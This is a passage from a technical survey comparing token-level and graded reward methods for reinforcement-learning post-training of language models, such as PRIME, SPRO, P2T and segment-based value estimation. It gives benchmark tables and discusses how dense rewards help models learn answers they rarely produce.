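PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, gets token rewards without a step scorer. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which shows that if a model's reward for a whole answer is the log-ratio of the answer's probability under that model to its probability under a reference model, training on right-or-wrong labels also yields scores for the parts. The token reward has the same log-ratio form as the DPO-based reward in RTO, but with the reward model in place of the DPO model. PRIME keeps training the reward model during reinforcement learning, using only outcome labels (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024).

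Wu and colleagues compared PRIME with GRPO, P2T and SPRO, a related method that puts the policy itself in the numerator. They trained all four from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same data. The table gives accuracy on two maths and two coding benchmarks, and the average over all six benchmarks tested.

| Method | AMC 2023 | MATH | CodeForces | CodeContests | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
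| GRPO | 23.6 | 51.8 | 28.6 | 28.1 | 33.5 |
| PRIME | 31.2 | 52.7 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 36.0 |
| SPRO | 31.9 | 53.6 | 29.4 | 32.1 | 38.4 |
| P2T | 33.8 | 55.4 | 32.3 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

PRIME averaged 2.5 points higher than GRPO but scored lower on both coding benchmarks. The comparison doesn't equalise compute, and PRIME has to run and update an additional model throughout training.

Singh and colleagues included a log-ratio reward "in the style of PRIME" in their gradient test, and its similarity to the direction of higher accuracy was −0.01. Their version used the policy in the numerator, which makes it closer to SPRO, so the result is only weak evidence about PRIME. It is in some tension with SPRO's 4.9-point lead over GRPO in the table. Either the gradient test misses a benefit that builds up over training, or SPRO's lead comes from something other than accurate token credit.

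The published results for segments also conflict. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of each segment by sampling endings, much as the Monte-Carlo reward does. One version of the method assigns a segment's advantage only to its low-probability tokens, on the grounds that these are where the solution could have gone differently. For short solutions, the paper reports accuracy 6 to 12 points higher than PPO and GRPO on GSM8K. For long ones, it reports that a version that arranges the endings in a tree to reduce sampling beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points on MATH500. The models in the MATH500 comparisons had the same limit on answer length, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, but that limit applied at evaluation and does not make their training budgets equal.

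The variant that Singh and colleagues trained on its own endings borrows from this tree method, and it scored 5.2 points below GRPO at equal time. They describe it as an adaptation, without the original's three-level tree or its restriction to low-probability tokens, so this result doesn't refute the original's published gains. They also note that VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the wall-clock time, even though it sampled nine endings at every reasoning step. Sampling endings can evidently be worth the extra computation when the alternative is PPO with a weak critic, though it wasn't when the alternative was GRPO in their own tests.

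### Graded scores and exploration

A more detailed score can also help a policy learn answers that it rarely produces. If a model solves a problem 3.9% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no correct one about 73% of the time. With pass-or-fail scoring in GRPO, the policy learns nothing from such a group. With a score that ranks near misses above worse failures, it can still learn from the group.

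*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a single AIME 2025 problem whose answer is 117. The graded reward used a 32-billion-parameter model to check each finished solution for five milestones, worth 0.05 to 0.25 each and 0.6 in total. A final answer of 118, which results from counting one solution twice, also earned 0.6, and 117 earned 1. In a simpler task, the policy had to produce an exact film quotation, and the graded reward was higher when its text needed fewer character edits to match the target. The table shows success rates before and after training.

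| Task and starting model | Before | Pass-or-fail reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem, already trained on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| AIME problem, unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, trained to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quotation, unmodified Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, unmodified Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The graded reward made a large difference when the model rarely succeeded at the start, but it added almost nothing when the model already succeeded a quarter of the time, and it failed when the starting rate was zero. In the third row, the average graded reward still rose to about 0.6, the value of a near miss, though the model never gave the right answer. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with almost no support in the starting model, but their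 zero-probability cases limit that claim. They also wrote the milestones for the one problem on which they trained and tested, so the AIME result shows only what an ideal graded reward can do.

These graded scores still come only at the end of an answer. Redistributing a checker's score across tokens couldn't provide the same help, because splitting a score of zero gives every token zero. In RLHF, the learned reward model's score is already graded, so the sparse baseline there has this advantage too.
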